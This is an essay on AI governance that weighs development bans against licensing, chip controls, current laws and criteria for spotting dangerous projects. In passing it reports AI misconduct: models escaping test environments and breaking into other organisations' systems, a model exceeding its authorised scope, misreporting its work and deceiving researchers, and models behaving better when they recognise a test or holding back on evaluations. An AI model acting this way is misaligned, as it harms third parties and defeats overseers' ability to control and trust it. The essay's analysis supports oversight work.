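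Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says China may lag by up to nine months. Experts in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026) also expect US chip restrictions to give China more reason to develop its own advanced chips. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) finds little evidence, past or present, that such controls keep a rival behind for long. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out that chip controls may slow a Chinese laboratory's next model but can't stop it from publishing one it has already trained.

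Chip controls can evidently slow a large country, perhaps by months. That could be valuable in an emergency, but a ban needs to last much longer. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose might do better, because China would help run the controls instead of working to defeat them. But if China left, its chip industry would make the treaty much harder to enforce than it would have been in 2022.

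### A sudden jump when a ban fails

If a ban stops large training runs while factories keep making faster chips and scientists keep finding better methods, a developer can use all these advances together when the ban ends or somebody breaks it. People in the field call this build-up an overhang. An opponent quoted in *Should we postpone AGI until we reach safety?* thinks an overhang would make the eventual leap to advanced AI faster and probably more dangerous.

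In an invented example, the largest data centres become ten times as powerful during a five-year ban, and training methods become three times as efficient every year. The first developer to break the ban could then train a model as if it had 10 × 3⁵, or 2,430, times the computation available at the start. Without a ban, developers might have made the same progress in smaller steps, with a chance to discover problems at each one.

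The draft treaty tries to prevent this by restricting research and allowing a cap on chip production. If data centres stopped growing and efficiency improved by only 10% a year, the factor after five years would be 1.6 instead of 2,430. A law that only limits the size of training runs offers no such protection. The objection is therefore strongest against milder bans, and supporters have to answer it by restricting more.

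They can also point out that hardware accumulates without a ban too, probably faster, because companies buy chips to race. And a jump in ability is less dangerous if safety research has advanced in the meantime. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger comes from technology getting ahead of safety knowledge, so a ban would still help if safety knowledge grew faster than the overhang.

### Benefits lost or delayed

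Scher and colleagues admit that under their treaty the world would go without some useful AI, the United States would give up its technological lead, industry and financial markets would suffer, and inspectors might leak trade or military secrets.

Existing models and specialised systems would stay legal, which would reduce these losses, but nobody knows by how much. Patients would lose little if most medical progress can come from specialised tools. They would lose more if it depends on systems that can plan and carry out research across many fields, because the ban would forbid those systems.

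Officials who restrict a technology early may also fail to foresee its benefits. The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan give the example of encryption in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. The American government feared that encryption would help criminals, so it limited exports, proposed a back door for the authorities, and criminally investigated a programmer who had released encryption software. Courts and later governments undid most of these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. An early ban on strong encryption could have prevented much of that, and few people would have been aware of the loss.

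For humanity as a whole, a delay is less serious than extinction because it is temporary, but patients may die before a cure arrives. If a ban lasted for decades, a large share of the people now alive would die before such cures arrived.

### Safety research without advanced systems

Scher and colleagues themselves expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in systems that a ban would forbid. One participant in the forum debate doubted that safety research could get far without also bringing AGI closer. If so, the conditions for lifting a strict ban might never be met, and a looser ban would let forbidden progress continue as safety research.

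Researchers would still have plenty to study, because existing models have faults that developers can't reliably remove. A ban might also bring more money and people into the field. According to the forum post, companies facing a possible halt would invest much more in alignment, since solving it would be their way to get the halt lifted.

Some companies hope to leave alignment research to early AGIs, but the ban would forbid building those systems. Scher and colleagues accept that the plan might work if developers were far more careful than they are now, but argue that an early AGI may not be capable enough to solve alignment quickly, and that a more capable one is more dangerous if it is misaligned. Developers would also need good evidence either that the system is aligned or that they can get useful work out of it even if it isn't.

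This makes the fourth objection a disagreement about which risk to take. Supporters of a ban would accept slower safety research to avoid relying on systems nobody fully understands. Their opponents think research on weaker models will eventually stop producing useful results, and that learning more is worth some danger. AI systems already do part of the research at leading companies, so the opponents' plan is less speculative than it was in 2025, but there is still no evidence that it would work on a superintelligence.

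### How reliable a ban has to be

A simple formula shows how these objections affect the case for a ban. Let w be the chance that enforcement itself causes a catastrophe, for example by starting a war. Let q be the chance that the ban holds, and r the chance of an AI catastrophe if it fails. Then:

Total risk = w + (1 − w)(1 − q)r

These numbers are invented to illustrate the reasoning. Suppose the chance that enforcement causes a catastrophe (w) is 2%, the chance that the ban works (q) is 70%, and the chance of an AI catastrophe if the ban fails (r) is 20%. The chance that enforcement causes no catastrophe, the ban fails, and an AI catastrophe follows is 0.98 × 0.3 × 0.2, or 5.9%. Adding the 2% from enforcement gives a total risk of catastrophe of 7.9%.

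If open development carries a risk of 10%, this ban is slightly safer. Here r is twice as high as the risk of open development, because a failed ban may leave the field to secretive developers and allow a sudden jump. To match the 10%, the ban has to hold with a probability of about 59%. That figure is sensitive to the other two:

| Risk from enforcement (w) | r = 10% | r = 20% | r = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
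| 0% | 0% | 50% | 75% |
| 2% | 18% | 59% | 80% |
| 5% | 47% | 74% | 87% |

*Minimum chance that the ban holds for it to be no riskier than open development at 10%.*

If a failed ban is no worse than open development, even an unreliable ban can be worth trying. If failure doubles or quadruples the danger, the ban has to be quite reliable. If enforcement is as risky as open development, no ban is worth it, however reliable. Someone who puts the risk of open development at 1% would therefore reject this ban, since enforcing it carries a risk of 2%.

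The formula overstates the ban's benefit because it sets AI risk to zero if the ban holds. Governments would eventually lift the ban, and the systems that followed might still be dangerous. If the risk at that point were 3%, the total in the first example would rise from 7.9% to 9.9%, and almost all of the ban's advantage would disappear. A ban therefore has to make AI safer by the time it ends, as well as prevent AI from arriving early.

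The formula also leaves out lost benefits. Suppose a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion or so people alive, and the ban reduces the risk from 10% to 7.9%. That would save about 170 million lives on average. About 60 million people die each year, and if the forbidden AI could have saved a tenth of them, the delay would lead to 6 million deaths a year. After about 28 years, those deaths would outnumber the lives saved. This ignores everyone who might be born later. People who give weight to future generations will accept a much longer delay, because extinction would prevent those lives altogether.

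### Resilience instead of denial

Kapoor and Narayanan think governments should spend less effort on keeping dangerous AI out of people's hands and more on resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They argued in an earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that drastic measures based on fear of an uncontrollable superintelligence could make matters much worse.

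Their main objection to denial is that it depends on a single chokepoint. Enriched uranium is hard to make, which helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons, but even that effort took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. The basic methods of AI are widely known, and they estimate that public models are only months behind the best private ones. To keep dangerous abilities scarce, governments would have to control which models anyone may publish, then perhaps where researchers may travel, and these controls would have to expand as the technology improved. One discovery that made training much cheaper could still defeat them, and the damage would be worse in a society that had relied on denial and not prepared.

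Kapoor and Narayanan use computer security as their model of resilience. Programs that search software for weaknesses have outperformed people for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders have benefited more than attackers, partly because they have better access to their own systems. Against biological attacks, governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, which would help whether or not the attacker uses AI. Kapoor and Narayanan expect some harm along the way. Teenagers once brought down major websites, and many hospitals, schools and power grids are still poorly defended. They also concede that the American government is bad at the patient work resilience requires, and that restricting access to advanced models may help for a short time.

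In the invented example, resilience would reduce both the risk of open development and the risk after a failed ban. If it halved them, to 5% and 10%, and the risk from enforcement stayed at 2%, a ban would need a 69% chance of holding, instead of 59%, to be safer than open development. Better defences would weaken the case for suppression because they would not reduce the dangers of enforcing it.

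Advocates of a ban answer that some attacks are much cheaper than any defence against them. Scher and colleagues give biological weapons as a possible example, and expect a superintelligence to invent others that nobody has prepared for. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), the physicist Michael Nielsen similarly worries about "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple methods by which a small group could do catastrophic damage. If no defence works against some of these recipes, he writes, the only protection may be to suppress the branches of science that lead to them. His extreme example is a cheap way to make a large black hole on Earth, which he considers implausible. He takes more seriously the possibility of self-replicating machines that are easy to build and hard to stop.

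Nielsen adds that an obedient superintelligence could be as dangerous as a rebellious one if it served a doomsday cult. Kapoor and Narayanan's examples of successful defence all involve human attackers with limited abilities, so they are much better evidence about hackers than about a system that can outthink the defenders. But nobody has shown that such a system would find a recipe for ruin. For the dangers existing models already pose, resilience has a practical advantage over a ban, because a hospital can repair its computers without waiting for the United States and China to agree.

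## How licensing would single out dangerous projects

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) set out an influential plan for licensing AI developers. Its 24 authors came from universities, think tanks and AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They wanted rules for "frontier" models, meaning highly capable general-purpose models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. They thought only the riskiest AI work justified licences, and feared that licensing the models of 2023 might be excessive.

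A company might want to train a general-purpose model to write software and plan laboratory experiments, using 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP on 50,000 H100 chips. The run would take about 47 days at the speed Scher and colleagues assume for their treaty.

### One project from registration to revocation

The company first registers the project by telling the regulator how much computation it will use, where the chips are and how it will protect the model from theft. An official checks that the filing is complete but does not yet judge the project. If the company fails to register, the regulator can fine it or ask a court to stop the run. Anderljung and colleagues suggest audits and legal protection for whistleblowers to uncover unregistered projects. They also want regulators to collect only the information they need and show it to few people, because the filings would interest spies.

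The regulator then determines whether the project needs a licence. Anderljung and colleagues would first set the trigger at a very large amount of training computation, then refine it as regulators learn which training runs produce dangerous abilities. Sanders and Casar's bill sets the trigger at 10²⁵ FLOP, a twentieth of what this company plans to use. The trigger has to depend on planned computation because the run would pass 10²⁵ FLOP on its third day, long before officials could review the project.

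Earlier proposals left this step to experts. Under Yampolskiy and Fox's plan, a board of AI researchers would read each research proposal and decide whether it concerned a system for a limited task or might lead to AGI. Wilson's expert body would instead judge a whole technology. A board can consider details that a numerical threshold leaves out, but it would have to read many proposals.

A project below the threshold needs no licence. This one is above it, so the company has to provide evidence of safety before training. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that the company should show adequate security, keep a register of safety incidents and assess the risks of the planned run. For the most advanced models, they also mention avoiding large jumps in ability from one generation to the next. Because the model doesn't exist yet and can't be tested, the regulator has to rely on evidence from smaller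 models, forecasts and the company's record.

If the regulator refuses, the company can't start the run. It can correct the fault and apply again, or plan a smaller model. Yampolskiy and Fox proposed denying risky projects funding or banning them partly or completely, with a possible exception for work on safety. Because this company pays for its own chips, withholding grants would do little to stop it, and only a ban would work.

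Once the model exists, the company and outside experts test it. Anderljung and colleagues want the tests to establish which dangerous abilities the model has and how well people can control it. An evaluator might check whether the model can help a beginner make a biological weapon, and whether it obeys when a user tells it to stop. Outside experts make it harder for the company to overlook bad results, although they may hesitate to criticise a company that pays them. If the company denies the outside experts the access they need, the regulator can reject the application.

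The regulator then decides whether to allow the model's release without restrictions, allow it with safeguards or forbid it. Anderljung and colleagues expect release with safeguards to be right in many cases. For example, the company might have to train the model further to refuse dangerous requests. The regulator could also allow only approved laboratories to use it at first.

Monitoring would continue after release because users find new ways to get more out of a model. The company would have to report serious accidents and repeat its risk assessment if it learned something important about the model's abilities. Regulators could demand documents and inspect the company's premises. These conditions work while the model runs on the company's own computers, but the company can no longer enforce them once it lets anyone download the model. Regulators therefore have good reason to be stricter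 about that kind of release.

If the regulator refuses the release, an American company could normally challenge the decision in court after using the agency's own appeal procedure. The court would check whether the agency had acted within the law and had a reasonable basis for its decision. The model should probably stay off the market during the appeal, because a mistaken release may be irreversible. But a long delay could ruin a small company that should have been allowed to release its model.

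Freedom of speech complicates such appeals in the United States. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, argue that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, the internal numbers that training produces. They also argue that restricting the open release of models or online access to them would be an administrative prior restraint (an official's veto over speech before publication), which American courts rarely accept.

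In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to go to court quickly and prove that a film lacked constitutional protection. If courts treated AI licences the same way, the government would have to prove that a model was dangerous, while most licensing schemes expect the developer to show that it is safe. Courts have been more lenient with permits that don't depend on what the applicant wants to say. A licence based on a model's ability to design weapons might count as such a permit, but no court has decided this.

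A regulator can also revoke a licence it has granted. Under the American Administrative Procedure Act, an agency normally has to give written notice and a chance to correct the problem first, but it can skip both if the violation was deliberate or public safety requires it. A company that lost its licence would switch the model off. Anderljung and colleagues reserve the harshest measures, including a ban from the market, for extreme cases, such as a company that keeps releasing models that help cybercriminals despite repeated instructions to stop.

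### Licences to train and licences to deploy

Our imagined company needed permission twice, once to train the model and once to release it. Many industries need permission only to release a product. A drug company, for example, can't sell a medicine until the authorities approve it. Anderljung and colleagues think a deployment licence alone may be inadequate for AI because a dangerous model can do harm before its release. Thieves may copy it, or an employee may leak it. Developers also use new models internally and test them on small groups of workers. Some may never release a model, and sell only the inventions it produces.

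| Source of harm | What a licence to deploy can do | What a licence to train can do |
|---|---|---|
| Theft before release | Nothing | Require good security before training starts |
| Use inside the company | Nothing, unless the law counts this as deployment | Limit what the company may use the model for |
| An accident during testing | Nothing, because testing comes before the decision | Require isolated computers for the tests |
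| Misuse by customers | Forbid the release or attach conditions | Stop the model from existing, if officials foresee the danger |

A deployment licence would make tests compulsory, so it could lead to more testing accidents unless it also set rules for how to run the tests. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) says that Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed testing incidents.

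Internal use of AI systems matters more now that they do much of the research at leading companies. A company that was refused a deployment licence could still use the model to design the model's successor, so a licence that applies only to sales may not cover the most dangerous use.

A regulator has to decide on a training licence before the model is trained, when it knows least about the risks, so it may stop a harmless model or approve a dangerous one. Anderljung and colleagues also warn that heavy rules could burden safety research. They want governments to help smaller developers with the costs, so that licensing doesn't drive out those that can't afford lawyers.

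Licences to develop something are less common than licences to sell it, but they exist. American engineers need a special certificate to test an experimental aircraft, and have to fly it under restrictions. Most people who handle certain dangerous germs and toxins have to register with the US government, pass security checks and admit inspectors. In both cases, the research itself can kill people who aren't involved in it.

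A regulator could reduce the guesswork by approving the training in stages. The imagined company might have to stop and test the model after 10²⁵, 5 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, which it would reach on days 3, 12 and 24 of training. If each review took two weeks, the 47-day run would take 89 days. In Gan's model, a slower pace greatly reduces the risk as long as every competitor has to slow down too. The reviews would also give officials evidence about the actual model while they could still stop its training.

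### What current laws require

The main Western laws on advanced AI require developers to disclose information, assess risks or report accidents. None of them requires a licence to train or release a general-purpose model.

| Rule | Permission to train | Permission to release | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No | No | Notification, testing, risk reduction, security and incident reports |
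| California's SB 53 | No | No | Published safety plans and incident reports |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No | No | Published safety plans and incident reports |
| White House Accord | No | No | Voluntary internal controls and outside audits |
| Bill by Sanders and Casar (not law) | Yes | Yes | A government charter and final approval |

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer trained it with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level, or of learning that it will. The imagined company would have to notify the Commission once it settled on its plans. It could argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission would decide.

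A developer of such a model has to test it, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. But it can put the model on the market without the Commission's approval. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to act afterwards to demand safeguards, restrict a model or have it withdrawn, and to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU can therefore do something like revoke a licence, even though it doesn't issue one. The Act mostly doesn't regulate research and development before a model reaches the market, so it offers limited protection against a model that is dangerous before release.

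California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and describe their risk assessments when they release a new model.

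SB 53 does cover some danger before release. Large developers must regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. But the law gives officials no power to stop the work, even if a summary is alarming. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is a weak deterrent for a company with $500 million in annual revenue, because it is 0.2% of that revenue.

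New York came closer to a prohibition. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as the death of 100 people. Developers would have judged the risk themselves, and the state could have sued if it disagreed. The governor negotiated changes, and the final law instead relies on disclosure duties similar to California's. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them.

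Congress could still override these state laws. A bipartisan draft from June 2026 would do so partly and temporarily, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

China comes closer to a deployment licence. Since August 2023, companies that offer the public a chatbot or similar service able to influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and file details with the authorities. In practice they wait for the authorities to accept the filing before they launch. Much of the testing looks for politically forbidden content, so a pass is little evidence of whether the model could escape human control. The rules also exempt models that companies don't offer to the public, which leaves the same gap as any deployment licence.

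### The White House Accord

The White House Accord of September 2026 calls for four layers of control at the six companies that signed it, according to Mascellino. The companies are to monitor their models' abilities and behaviour during training and after release. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor checks it again. A committee of independent board members receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

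The companies later agreed on dates, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to hold the board committee's first meeting. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

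The Accord covers training, which many laws neglect, but it creates no legal duties. President Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. An auditor who finds a serious fault can report it to the board, but no official can stop the model. The signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. If Congress did so, it could require a good audit before release, and the Accord would become the basis of a licence.

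### Informal permission in the United States

American companies have sometimes needed the government's agreement anyway. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order Trump signed on 2 June, asked officials to design a voluntary scheme for models with advanced abilities in cyberattack and defence. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models the scheme covers. Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licences.

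Within weeks the government had restricted two models. It revoked public access to Anthropic's Fable over security fears, according to *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation (FAI). Newer versions of Fable are now on public sale. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI, under pressure from the administration, at first offered GPT-5.6 only to users the government had vetted. OpenAI said it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default". FAI concluded that the order had in practice created an involuntary licensing system.

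Just Security, an online law journal, argues that the administration could not lawfully require licences unless an existing or new law authorised it to, and that courts would quickly stop it if it tried. But a company that depends on the government's goodwill may comply without going to court.

The government finished its detailed framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In October it was still unclear which models the framework covered and who was allowed to read it (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026). Twenty-eight organisations with very different politics, including Public Citizen and Americans for Prosperity, had asked Trump to release it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). They accepted that some parts might have to stay secret, but thought the public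 should know the standards behind a power to restrict access to AI.

The informal system can act quickly, and it has stopped particular models while others stayed on the market. But a developer can't prepare for a test whose standards are secret, and the executive order gives nobody a right to enforce it in court. A licensing law could keep details of the weapons tests classified and still publish the criteria, set deadlines and allow appeals.

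### OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

Developers sometimes choose to withhold a model themselves. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The company had planned to launch the model in October and expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help.

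*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within the scope its users had authorised and one of whether it accurately reported what it had done. The model had also tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers, according to reports that Gangwar (2026) summarises in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*.

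This is a real example of selective curbing, with the developer acting as regulator. Tests revealed a problem before release, and the company withheld that model while continuing to sell others. This is good evidence that evaluations can catch at least some faults in time. A public regulator could have applied a similar test, although comparing a model with its predecessor is little use for judging safety if the predecessor was itself unsafe.

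OpenAI stopped the release after it had trained the model, so the decision did nothing about risks during training. OpenAI also set its own standard and could have changed it. It lost fairly little by holding the model back, because GPT-6 Astra had gone on sale earlier that month and GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. A company might decide differently if withholding a model meant losing the lead to a competitor for a year. The decision also didn't bind OpenAI's competitors, which limits how much it could reduce the overall risk.

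## Whether criteria can tell a dangerous project from a harmless one

Selective curbing works only if officials can tell which projects to stop. They can judge a project by how much computation it uses, what the finished model can do, what its developers say they are working on, or how carefully they work. Each of these criteria lets some dangerous projects through, stops some harmless ones, and becomes less accurate as the technology changes.

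### Training compute

Training compute appeals to regulators because they can count it in advance and because bigger training runs have generally produced more capable models. But it is only an indirect measure of what a model can do, and an even more indirect measure of how dangerous the model is.

California's SB 53 counts a model as a frontier model only if it took more than 10²⁶ operations (Goodwin, a law firm, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released that year had taken fewer, including some that advanced the frontier. Many took considerably fewer, according to a passage from the statement quoted by the forum user backslashN in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). Many people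 had assumed that the best models were well above the threshold.

A Claude model that took 9 × 10²⁵ operations would fall on different sides of the existing and proposed lines:

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Status of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ | Prohibited |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Presumed to pose systemic risk |
| Bill by Sanders and Casar | 10²⁵ | Needs a government charter |
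| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Not a frontier model |

California's SB 53 probably covers Anthropic. The law applies to any developer that has trained a frontier model or started to, and Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks the largest Claude models may well have exceeded the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. But developers must describe their risk assessments at release only for frontier models, so a company could release a very capable model trained with slightly less compute without describing any.

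A lower threshold would cover more of these models, along with more small companies. Anthropic has drafted a federal bill that sets the threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objected that this would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he also said leading models use around 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold. Four days later, Kaplan's disclosure showed that some leading models use less than ten times the threshold. A threshold high enough to exempt every start-up would therefore also exempt some of the world's most capable models.

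Sacks is right that a run of 10²⁵ FLOP is no longer a large project. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, it would take about 2.8 million hours on one H100 chip. At a rental price of $2.50 an hour, that costs $7 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford.

A fixed threshold becomes less accurate over time because better training methods let developers build more dangerous models below it, while cheaper chips bring more ordinary projects above it. Regulators could try to correct this by changing the threshold, but under SB 53 California's Department of Technology can only recommend a new definition to the legislature. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general adjust the threshold, according to MultiState's *California’s Newsom to Decide on AI Safety Bill, Again*.

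Training compute also leaves out the computation a developer uses to run a model, which can matter a great deal if thousands of copies work together or each copy reasons for hours. A small model trained on a large model's answers may get much of its ability from computation that isn't counted in its own total.

Some developers have discussed a different measure, pretraining loss. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on this loss and promise not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts. Researchers often convert loss into a number called perplexity. A perplexity of 8 means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight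 equally likely options for the next piece of text.

A limit on loss would stay effective longer than a limit on compute, because it would still apply if a more efficient training method reached the same loss with less compute. But pretraining loss doesn't depend on the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. A developer could therefore stay within the limit and still make its model much more capable. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but thinks that any system of limits would have to make up for its drawbacks.

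### Capability evaluations

A capability evaluation tests whether a system can do something dangerous, so it comes closer than compute to what a regulator wants to know. In an example from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, novices attempt the main steps of a simulated biological attack, some with the model's help and some without, and evaluators measure how much the model improves their success rate. Some developers state in advance which abilities would be intolerable without safeguards, such as enabling people with basic technical training to make weapons of mass destruction.

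Success in such a test is strong evidence that the model has the ability. Failure is much weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the evaluators may have asked in the wrong way, given the model poor tools or stopped too soon, or the model may have held back.

AI models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, found that models misbehaved less often when their written reasoning showed that they suspected a test. Anthropic found the same year that one of its models misbehaved somewhat more when researchers suppressed its internal signs of recognising a test. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio leads, warned that this recognition had become more common and that dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. A model may therefore do well on a test partly because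 it recognised the test.

Rare behaviour is hard to catch even if the model does not detect the test. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 10,000 tasks. Evaluators who watch it do 1,000 tasks have a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If customers then give it a million tasks a day, it will do the dangerous thing about 100 times a day.

Evaluators also can't use a test to tell which of the best models is more capable once those models all pass every task, so they have to invent harder tasks that take longer to set up and mark. In November 2026 researchers at METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were improving quickly and becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Trials with human novices are especially slow, and a company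 may have trained a better model by the time the results come in.

When the evidence is unclear, somebody has to make a judgement. thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, a blog post about a model that Anthropic released in February 2026, supports the release but argues that the company's process for making such decisions was breaking down and might not give the right answer for the next major model. This is one critic's opinion, though it fits METR's later finding. The tests seem to be less informative for models near a dangerous level, where a regulator most needs them, than for models clearly below or above it.

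### Purpose and research topic

Officials could instead ask what a project is for. They might leave alone a team building software to read X-rays and stop a team trying to build AGI. They could do this before either team bought any chips, and without testing anything.

Goertzel and Pitt's objection to regulation, that no clear line divides narrow AI from AGI, applies most directly here. They believed that the two differ in kind, but thought that nobody could turn the difference into a rigorous test for systems partway to AGI. About a dozen AGI experts had tried to devise such tests at a workshop. They reached no firm conclusion, and recommended combining the results of several evaluations and using judgement. Goertzel and Pitt also asked at exactly what level of intelligence a government would ban a search engine, a call-centre chatbot or a cleaning robot. OpenCog, an open-source project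 aimed at AGI, had components that were also useful as narrow AI.

"Attention Is All You Need", a 2017 Google paper, introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and tested it mainly on translation. An official who judged projects by topic would therefore have classed it as language software, which supports those who doubt that criteria can identify dangerous projects.

Narrow systems can also be dangerous. In 2022 researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, reported that they had changed a drug-discovery program to favour toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In less than six hours it generated 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX. The program had no general intelligence, and its stated purpose was medical.

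Legislators can still write a rule when the boundary is blurred. They often draw a somewhat arbitrary line, such as a speed limit, and accept some mistakes on either side. The EU AI Act already distinguishes general-purpose models from others, and most of the largest projects are easy to classify because their developers openly say they want to build AGI. But if a law punished them for saying so, they would probably describe the same work differently. Purpose is therefore more useful for exempting projects whose data and design limit them to one task than for finding dangerous ones.

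If officials list forbidden methods, researchers may use any new method until someone adds it to the list. Scher and colleagues instead propose a list of permitted methods for medium-sized training runs, which forbids every new method until officials approve it. This is safer against surprises, but it also blocks harmless inventions, and the delay grows with the number of inventions waiting for review.

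### The developer's safety practices

A regulator can also look at how a developer works, including how it guards its models against theft, who can halt a training run, and what happens after a bad test result. Good practices can help even with dangers that nobody predicted, because a company that watches its systems closely is more likely to notice something strange. They don't show that a project is safe, though, because even a careful company can build a system that nobody knows how to control. A regulator that judged projects only by these practices could also mistake a careless company's harmless chatbot for a dangerous project.

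American states have mostly chosen this criterion. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes how California, New York and Illinois have based their laws on transparency, safety plans and incident reports. But California's law, SB 53, sets no particular standard for the plans. According to a California Assembly analysis, developers only have to state whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, meaning those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The state can fine a company for breaking its own plan, so a company with a vague plan has less to fear than one with a strict one.

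In November 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations that would change this. Under them, the state would set minimum standards, and independent testers would check companies during training, development and deployment. The state could also order an emergency shutdown and limit the use of AI to design its successors without human input.

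Outsiders have trouble judging a company's practices because the company holds most of the evidence. Anthropic admits this in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and plans to give independent evaluators about as much access as its own risk assessors have. Even with that access, the public may not see much more of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers' work, which is a reasonable aim if a race is dangerous. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* similarly notes that an Anthropic risk report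 from February 2026 relied substantially on internal tests and monitoring that the public couldn't see.

Incident reports should reveal bad practices, but the law has to define which incidents count. When AI agents at OpenAI escaped their restrictions and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, California said the event didn't meet the reporting threshold in SB 53, the state's AI safety law (Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). SB 53 defines a serious incident largely by death or injury, so it didn't cover the kind of warning regulators would most want to study, in which a system got out of control but hurt nobody.

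A company's safety practices can deteriorate within months of an inspection, before the regulator checks again, if the company loses its best safety staff or cuts the computing budget for safety work. Even if the company maintains its standards, they may be inadequate for its next model. For example, security that stops ordinary criminals may not stop a foreign intelligence service, which has more reason to steal a more powerful model.

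### What a small error rate means

If 1,000 projects apply for licences and 10 of them are dangerous, a test that catches 90% of dangerous projects and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones would block 9 of the 10 dangerous projects and about 50 of the 990 harmless ones. Only about 15% of the blocked projects would be dangerous, so most of the developers who complained of unfair treatment would be right.

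A test that detects 90% of dangerous projects would miss an average of one in ten. If its mistakes are independent, the chance that it catches all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, so there is a 65% chance that at least one gets through. For a 95% chance of catching all ten, the test would have to detect 99.5% of dangerous projects.

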